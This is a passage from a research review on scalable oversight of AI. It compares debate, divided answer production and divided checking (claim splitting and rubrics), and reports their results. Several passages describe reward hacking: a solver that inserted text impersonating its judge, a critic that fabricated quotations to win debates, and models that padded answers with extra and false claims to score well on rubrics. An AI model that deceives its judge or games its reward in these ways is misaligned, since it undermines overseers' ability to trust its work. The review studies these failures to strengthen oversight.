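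Unfortunately, the estimator can do the same to a correct argument. If a conclusion depends on all ten subclaims, the estimator can reject it by treating one unidentified subclaim as false, and its probability for each subclaim is again off by only 10 percentage points. With 1,000 subclaims, each probability would be off by only 0.1 points.

The method therefore requires a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. For the argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however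 many studies there are. The estimator would have to be off by about 25 percentage points on each favourable study to deny the claim, and the prover can exploit that error.

The prover also has to know the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. If both conditions hold, an honest prover wins against any estimator. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The method may therefore reject correct arguments, but it shouldn't reward a prover for being wrong most of the time. These guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each debate.

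There is also a practical difficulty, because the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. But the method saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than *q*, which requires many subclaims.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. How to use the method with language models is still an open question. Mathematical proofs are a poor fit because they depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for less exact subclaims.

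### Quotations, opposition or division?

Judges may do better with a debate because it gives them quotations from a text they can't read, because opponents choose and challenge the evidence, or because it divides the question. Most experiments have tested only the first two.

Irving and colleagues ran an early test in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters took turns revealing the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, so the gain came from having opponents select the evidence.

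The first trials with people and long texts found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. Its sixteen judges had up to five minutes per judgement and limited time with the story. With only a weak incentive to abstain, they answered correctly 72.2% of the time when they saw the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time when they didn't. In both cases they saw the quotations that the writers had picked. The earlier trial had found that such quotations help, so the follow-up tested only whether the arguments help beyond the quotations.

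Debate did better when the judges couldn't read the story at all. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly experienced debaters, to argue and judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

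Quotations explain how judges in both conditions could do better than guessing, but they don't explain why judges did better in debates. Consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined, and revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get some key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. The extra 10 points in debates therefore seem to come from having an opponent. They didn't come from dividing the evaluation, because one judge followed each whole exchange.

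When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used far fewer quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers, which made its dishonest consultancies easy to detect.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as debaters and judges on nine tasks, again with a single judge reading each whole debate. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. On the tasks where only the debaters could see an article, it also beat a judge answering alone, but not a judge who had read the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. The gain over answering alone thus came mainly from seeing quotations from the article. Having an opposing debater produced the gain over consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat when the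 consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### Newer results with nothing hidden from the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives debate better support in cases where there is no hidden text to quote. It tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of that model acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much the judge's score improved when it heard from the critic as well as the proposer. The score averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones.

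| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked its criticisms instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues regard this rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the gain came from one independent critique, which is hardly a debate and doesn't divide the work of checking the answer.

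Training a solver against a critic also helps. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the solver that learned to fool its judge with one trained against a critic. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. With the critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is more important because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when training should stop.

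The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solver's answer. Adding a rebuttal by the solver partly compensated for the judge's weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that also raised the solver's accuracy, but in which the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

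Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to human judges, collecting 507 judgements in five experiments. The questions were about unfamiliar technology, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. No text was hidden, so the improvement came from the opposing arguments, though 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people read the same debate and cast weighted votes, which is ensembling because every voter judged the whole question.

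Debate helped language models less consistently as judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Judges in these experiments and the other two from 2026 didn't rule on separate pieces of an argument, so the results can't show whether recursive debate would work.

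## Language-model systems that divide both the answer and the check

While most debate experiments kept a single judge for the whole exchange, other researchers were building systems in which each call to a language model handles only a small part of a task. Some of these systems divide the production of an answer, some divide the checking, and a few do both. Those few are the closest anyone has come to directly comparing the two approaches.

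### Summarising a book from summaries of its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the books averaged over 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds of summarising.

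People supervised the model at individual nodes of this tree. They either wrote a summary or chose the better of two summaries by the model, and their choices trained a reward model. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the bottom level consisted of other summaries. The same tree therefore divided both the writing and the checking.

This saved a lot of time. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. But labellers who see only summaries can't notice what the summaries got wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A summary one level up that repeats this mistake is faithful to its input, so it deserves a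 good rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book, but their models couldn't read enough text at once to consult it too.

Labellers who had read the books then rated the final summaries. The best model got 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%, but on average it did much worse than people. The final summaries also got lower ratings than the outputs of any individual task in the tree, because mistakes from every level end up in them. Labellers agreed with each other less when the text they had to work from was incoherent, so poor summaries also made the checking less reliable.

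The study supports Ought's argument that a model learns better from a score than from an example to copy. On the passages, a model trained on 10,000 human summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 human summaries, and making a comparison took a labeller only about a third as long as writing a summary. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well, so the advantage appeared only after the model had learned a good deal by imitation.

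Nobody trained an undivided system for comparison. Wu and colleagues estimated that the same labour would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books, and they thought training on these probably wouldn't have worked. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the comparison would be much easier to run today.

### Answering questions about papers, and checking summaries of them

Ought studied how to divide the production of answers, and its spin-off Elicit later studied how to divide the checking. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) divided the work of answering questions about research papers, using an OpenAI model from 2022. One question was whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. An undivided method put the paper into the prompt and asked the question. Their best method asked about each paragraph separately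 and combined the replies. To describe the placebo, it ranked the paragraphs by relevance and answered from the most relevant ones.

In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) checked each summary by splitting it into claims, estimating the probability that the source supports each claim, and multiplying the probabilities. ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available, so they scored each claim 0 or 1, and a single rejected claim was enough to reject the summary, as under Ought's weakest-link rule. They tested whether the method could tell faithful summaries from ones with a subtle hallucination (a statement that the source doesn't support).

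| Task | Number of cases | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 69% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 30% | 65% |
| Spot hallucinations, with ChatGPT | 4,000 | 63.3% | 71.2% |
| Spot hallucinations, with GPT-4 | 4,000 | 75.5% | 76.2% |

The undivided ChatGPT method listed and checked all the claims in one reply, so it closely matches the divided method. The undivided GPT-4 method reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

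The tasks differ too much to conclude that dividing the production helped more than dividing the check, although it seems to have. Research papers are long, and Reppert and colleagues attribute most of their gains to helping the model use long texts. If their model had needed to check a claim against a whole paper, dividing the check might have helped just as much. The placebo question was also unusually easy to divide, since one sentence in one paragraph often answers it. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% right. The gain in describing the placebo was only seven more right answers, 13 instead of 6.

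On their other tasks, Reppert and colleagues started with a two-step method in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. Their changes raised accuracy on questions about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%. Selecting paragraphs better, with a separate judgement on each one, added 17 points. The other 14 came from adding worked examples to the prompt, which doesn't involve dividing the question. But on questions about how well patients had kept to their treatment, adding a step to narrow down the selected paragraphs reduced accuracy from 61% to 54%.

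The GPT-4 result in the table is small enough to be due to chance. A stronger model may gain less from having claims presented one at a time, at least when the text is short.

George and Stuhlmüller also used the divided check to improve GPT-4's summaries of scientific abstracts. When they asked GPT-4 to find and correct the false claims in its own summaries, the number of detected hallucinations per summary rose from 1.55 to 2.13. When they gave it a separate critique of each unsupported sentence, the number fell from 1.26 to 0.69. They don't explain why the starting figures differ. The method that detected the hallucinations works sentence by sentence, much like the critiques, so some revisions may have passed the check without becoming more accurate.

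George and Stuhlmüller reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed every time GPT-4 had accepted a claim, but only 66% of the time when it had rejected one. GPT-4's acceptances of single claims were therefore reliable here, but a summary could still pass if it left out the most important paper.

### One scheme for judging and for writing

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applies one scheme to both producing answers and checking them. A model splits the task into branches, works on each separately, and merges the results.

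In the judging task, the model chooses the better of two chatbot answers. It first reads the question and writes a list of criteria. For a request to write about a trip to Hawaii, these might include relevance and clarity. Separate calls score both answers on each criterion, and the model adds up the scores or weighs them itself. It then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order and declares a tie if the verdicts differ.

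The writing task was to write a short story that includes ten given concepts. The model splits the concepts into two groups, picks a topic, writes a story for each group, and merges the two stories into one.

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023. The judging results are for questions about writing.

| Method | Judging: agreement with people | Writing: stories with all ten concepts |
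|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43% | 22% |
| A plan, then one attempt | 43% | 21% |
| Several attempts, then a vote or a choice | 52% | 24% |
| Divided | 55% | 28% |

The fairest comparison is with several undivided attempts, because for judging, Saha and colleagues sampled as many verdicts as the divided method had criteria. Compared with that baseline, division added 3 points in judging and 4 in writing. Three quarters of the judging improvement over a single attempt came from sampling several verdicts, without dividing the task. The writing gain was four stories out of 100, which could easily be chance.

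Division has a clearer advantage on other measures. The order of the answers changed the verdict in 52% of cases with one attempt, 36% with several attempts and 17% with the divided method. The average share of concepts missing from a story was 27%, 20% and 15% respectively.

But these results can't show whether division helps more with writing an answer or checking it. The gain in writing is measured by the share of complete stories and the gain in checking by agreement with human judges, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The two divisions also differ, because each writer saw only half of the concepts, while each judge read both answers in full and considered one aspect of them. Ought's judges, who were limited to 650 characters, had a much harder job.

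### A million steps without an error

The most extreme division of production so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

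Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the rules, a procedure to follow, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has almost no chance of finishing. The probability of making every move correctly is 0.999<sup>1,048,575</sup>, which is less than 1 in 10<sup>455</sup>. So Meyerson and colleagues had several calls vote on each move, and continued until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a call gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

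1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the probability of solving the whole puzzle:

| Error rate of a single call | *k* = 1 (no correction) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely in the first row and 100 times less likely in the second. The lead therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, reaching a lead of three takes about three votes per move, or 3.2 million calls in total. The system used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

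This works only because the steps are small. If each call made 10,000 moves, only about 1 attempt in 22,000 would be entirely right, and the votes would almost never match. The computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The calculation also assumes that every step has a right answer that the model gives more often than any wrong one. In this puzzle, the prompt ensures that each step has a right answer by giving a rule for choosing the move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disc, the model should move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code can follow this procedure. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and left finding the plan for later work. Each worker also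 received everything it needed, because the position and the previous move determine the next one. In Ought's Mosaic trial, people had to work out what a stranger elsewhere in the tree needed to know.

Voting does much less for other kinds of work. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that many different programs can correctly solve the same programming task, so correct answers may split the vote. On one set of programming problems, voting among five samples improved accuracy by only 2 points. When a model is usually wrong, voting lowers its accuracy. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of being right to about 23%.

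Mistakes also have to be fairly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, one move took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for that move, the model read the list of discs on a peg from the wrong end and treated the bottom disc as the top one. To reduce shared mistakes, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%, because the model tended to get confused and repeat the same reasoning.

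None of these workers judged another's answer, since the system only counted matching ones. Meyerson and colleagues added judges in a smaller experiment on multiplication. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted for the best proposal, and the system chose among the solutions in a similar way. It solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. The system both divided the work of producing the answer and voted on every part, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

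### Results at equal budgets

A divided system usually makes more model calls than an undivided one, so it may do better just because it uses more computation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 control for this, either for the answer or for the check.

A single agent often produces answers as well as a team does. *PACE* (2026) reviews an experiment by Tran and Kiela on questions that require combining several facts. With a limit of 100 reasoning tokens, a group of models that debated the answer beat a single model by 7.7 points, but the limit cut off the reasoning of both. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single model led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on household tasks in a text-based world. The team led by 1.5 points, a difference that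 could easily be due to chance. With two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

When models write programs with formal proofs of correctness, the effect of dividing the work depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) found that splitting the work into subgoals improved results for Gemini 3 but worsened them for GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. In *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of a set of statements about code when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro first divided the work. Part of that gain may be due to help from GPT-5.2 Pro, which is a stronger model.

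*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a theory that could explain the mixed results. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a team loses something at every handoff. Dividing the work helps if the first loss is larger. Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong late in a long task but only 1% wrong with a fresh start, and each handoff does as much harm as 3 points of added error. Handing over is then better by 1 point. If a newer model gets only 2% wrong late in the task, handing over is worse by 2 points. The case for dividing production therefore weakens as models get better at handling long texts, and the same reasoning should apply to a judge who has to read a long answer.

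Division has done better on the checking side in one test. The method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) breaks a solution into parts, proposes errors in them, and takes several votes on whether each proposed error is real. The paper compares this with spending the same number of tokens on up to 64 verdicts on the whole solution. With a limit on how often either method could make one kind of mistake, the divided method made the other kind no more often than whole-solution voting at every budget tested. But the comparison favored the divided method by using its best result over two adjustable settings, while whole-solution voting had only one. The possible depths of division also included zero, meaning no division, so some of the gain may come from looking for specific errors and confirming them.

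*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) shows that the choice of what to divide can matter more than whether to divide. Judges had to decide how well a reference answer supported another answer. Where completeness mattered, splitting the answer into claims gave less accurate verdicts than judging it whole, and used more tokens. On one of the tests, splitting the reference instead and asking whether the answer covered each claim was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the answer whole, and used 28% to 29% more tokens. This makes sense because a fact missing from the answer still appears in the list of claims from the reference.

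A fixed budget also limits what division can achieve in theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares one check of a whole argument with many small checks that share the same total effort. Each small check gets only part of that effort, and all of them must succeed for a judge to accept the argument. Division therefore helps only if the small checks are sufficiently easier than the single check.

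### The comparison that is still missing

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that divides both the production and the checking of answers to the same questions with the same amount of computation. Two studies meet some of these conditions. Pandit and colleagues had models solve and check the same mathematical problems, but didn't match the computation or give each judge only part of a proof. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) matched the computation but divided neither task. It compared voting among many solutions with having a trained verifier check fewer of them. On a set of mathematical problems, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. This result is a reason not to assume that checking is the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

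Any ranking of divided production against divided checking on current evidence is confounded, because the two were tested on different tasks, with different measures of success and against baselines of different strength. Some of the divided systems also had worked examples, a stronger model to plan the work, or a procedure that people already knew.

An experiment could remove most of these differences by using one model, one set of questions with known answers and one budget of tokens for four methods:

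- The model answers the question in one piece, with the whole budget for reasoning.
- It divides the question and combines the partial answers.
- It writes several answers in one piece, then judges each as a whole and picks the best.
- It writes several answers in one piece, then divides the judgement of each and picks the best.

The increase in the share of questions answered correctly from the first method to the second would measure how much dividing production helps, and the increase from the third to the fourth would measure how much dividing the check helps. Both results would depend on how well the experimenters had designed each division. They would also apply only to answers that a model gives in good faith. To test the checks against deception, the experimenters would have to add deliberately misleading answers.

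## Rubrics, claims and proof steps: divided checking in present use

Training can produce misleading answers without experimenters adding them, because a model rewarded for passing a check becomes more likely to give any misleading answer that passes. Developers now train models against divided checks and use such checks to grade finished work. Most of these checks are simpler than Ought's trees. Someone divides a text into claims, a solution into steps, or the standard for a good answer into criteria. A language model then judges each piece, and a formula combines the verdicts.

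### Splitting a text into claims

Two early systems of this kind, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), checked biographies that language models had written. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, describe the procedure that such systems share:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each meant to state a single fact.
2. A search finds evidence about each claim, for example in Wikipedia.
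3. A verifier, usually another model, judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts.

FActScore and SAFE report precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. A biography with 27 supported claims out of 30 scores 90%. Precision doesn't account for omissions, so a biography containing only five easily supported facts can score 100%.

A system that has to accept or reject the whole text needs a different formula. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the weakest-link rule, which accepts a text only if the evidence supports every claim. Hu and colleagues thought this rule too sensitive to a single mistake by the verifier. They instead accepted a text if the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores was above 0.5. If three claims score 0.9 and a fourth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.48 and the text fails, although the ordinary average is 0.73.

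Errors compound under the strict rule, as they did in Ought's trial with film reviews, but have little effect on precision. If a verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, a text of 30 true claims fails the strict rule 45% of the time, but its average precision is 98%.

Splitting a statement into parts can expose an error that a single verdict would miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when the evidence strongly supports two parts of a statement, a verifier may accept the whole statement even though the evidence contradicts the third part. But splitting can also destroy information. A careless splitter turns the true sentence "Surgery costs more than glasses in the first year but less over ten years" into "Surgery costs more than glasses" and "Surgery costs less than glasses", and no verifier can accept both. Splitting can also let a false statement pass.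 If "The trial stopped early because of complications" becomes "The trial stopped early" and "There were complications", both parts can be true even if the trial stopped because it ran out of money.

Hu and colleagues found many errors like these. In a passage about a Russian fighter aircraft, FActScore's splitter produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the performance was a factor in. VeriScore, a later variant that keeps only verifiable claims, left the sentence out.

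The table shows how splitting affected balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts. Guessing scores 50%.

| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT's answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
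| ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, FActScore's splitter slightly helped a verifier that was barely better than guessing and cost a good one nearly 9 points. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the gain from splitting:

gain = *A*(*k*<sub>d</sub>) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*<sub>o</sub>) × (1 − *e*).

*A*(*k*) is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, where *k*<sub>o</sub> is the complexity of the original and *k*<sub>d</sub> is the average complexity of the pieces. The error rate of a single search is *e*, and *E* is the combined error from splitting the text and running many searches. If *e* is 2% and *E* is 10%, a weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 70% on whole texts to 85% on pieces gains about 8 points in overall accuracy, while a strong one whose accuracy rises only from 90% to 93% loses about 4.5 points.

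They also tested texts of one to nine sentences, splitting each into a set number of claims. For nine-sentence texts, the verifier's F1 score, which falls when the verifier rejects supported texts or accepts unsupported ones, rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For single sentences, the score was highest without splitting.

The evidence also has to match the subclaims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims into subclaims raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each subclaim came with its own evidence. It made almost no difference when every subclaim came with the evidence for the whole claim. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers made verdicts worse, mainly because some subquestions concerned side issues and misled the model's reasoning.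 Splitting also costs more, by a factor of two to four in *MiniCheck*, where it barely changed GPT-4's accuracy.

In all these systems a model does the splitting, often with nobody checking the result. When Hu and colleagues had a model check FActScore's claims for errors and revise them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on ChatGPT's answers rose from 57.9% to about 67%. But correcting the errors hardly changed the scores in *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health and found problems in 11 of 120 hand-checked segments. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a splitter to suit its verifier, but the splitter still sometimes left a statement with several parts whole, and the verifier then accepted the statement on partial evidence.

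In these studies, the models that wrote the texts were not being trained to score well on the check. A model rewarded for precision could raise its score by adding obvious truths or leaving out every claim that was hard to support.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Unlike a list of claims, which comes from the answer itself, a rubric can reveal an omission because someone can write its criteria before any answer exists.

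*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has some of the largest rubrics, for reproducing a machine-learning paper's experiments from scratch. Each of the 20 papers has a tree of requirements. The root might require a reproduction of the paper's main contributions, and the levels below specify the methods, runs and results in increasing detail. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper. The designers kept dividing requirements until they thought an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes.

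A judge scores each leaf 0 or 1, and every node above gets the weighted average of its children's scores. Suppose the root has two children, "the methods work" with weight 3 and "the results match" with weight 2. A submission that passes 80% of the first branch and none of the second scores (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0)/5 = 48%. Under the weakest-link rule, it would score 0. Averaging suits a benchmark meant to measure partial progress, but a submission can get a respectable score even if its main result doesn't match.

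People did the dividing here, and each rubric took several weeks of work with one of the paper's original authors. Starace and colleagues found that the leading models of the time couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. They used a model as the judge because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission. For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files. To test the judge, experts graded, leaf by leaf, attempts to reproduce five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the experts at an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and grading a submission cost about $66.

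HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a flat rubric for each of 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each between −10 and +10 points. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that advises calling an ambulance and recommends the dangerous dose, but doesn't ask when the pain began, earns 2 of 15 points, or 13%.

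*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes how HealthBench compares model graders with people. Physicians supplied 60,896 judgements on whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 against human graders in medicine and science, about the same as the agreement between human graders.

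This limits what agreement can establish. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of that variation is inconsistency and how much is real disagreement about the case. Dividing an answer into small criteria evidently doesn't make every criterion easy to judge.

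### Rubric scores as a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on questions that have no automatic check. A strong model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is

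Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>,

where *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. An answer that satisfies the essential criterion, avoids the pitfall and misses an important point earns 1.9/2.6, or 0.73.

They also tried undivided judging, in which the judge receives the whole list and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what to look for. The table shows HealthBench scores after training with different rewards, each a single overall score.

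| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both supplied the training rewards and graded the answers in the main HealthBench comparison. Some of the gain there may therefore come from learning to fit that model's grading biases. Rubric training also improved results by up to 7% over direct scoring on a multiple-choice science test, where a grading model's biases cannot explain the gain.

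Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which training with checkable answers for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than training with either alone.

### How models learn to game a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways a rising rubric score can be misleading. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important.

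To study the first, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B as judge. Every 25 updates, they had three leading models recheck the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. With the weaker judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

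In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or hadn't mentioned. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The two judges made these mistakes in almost the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

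A better judge didn't solve the second problem. The three leading models compared answers from a model trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120B to answers from the original model. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise.

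About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but listing every way it could be wrong, too long or irrelevant is nearly impossible. A model can therefore gain points by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers grew longer and contained more false claims during training, though they don't claim to have proved the cause. The judges without a rubric were also models with their own preferences, so human readers might have objected less.

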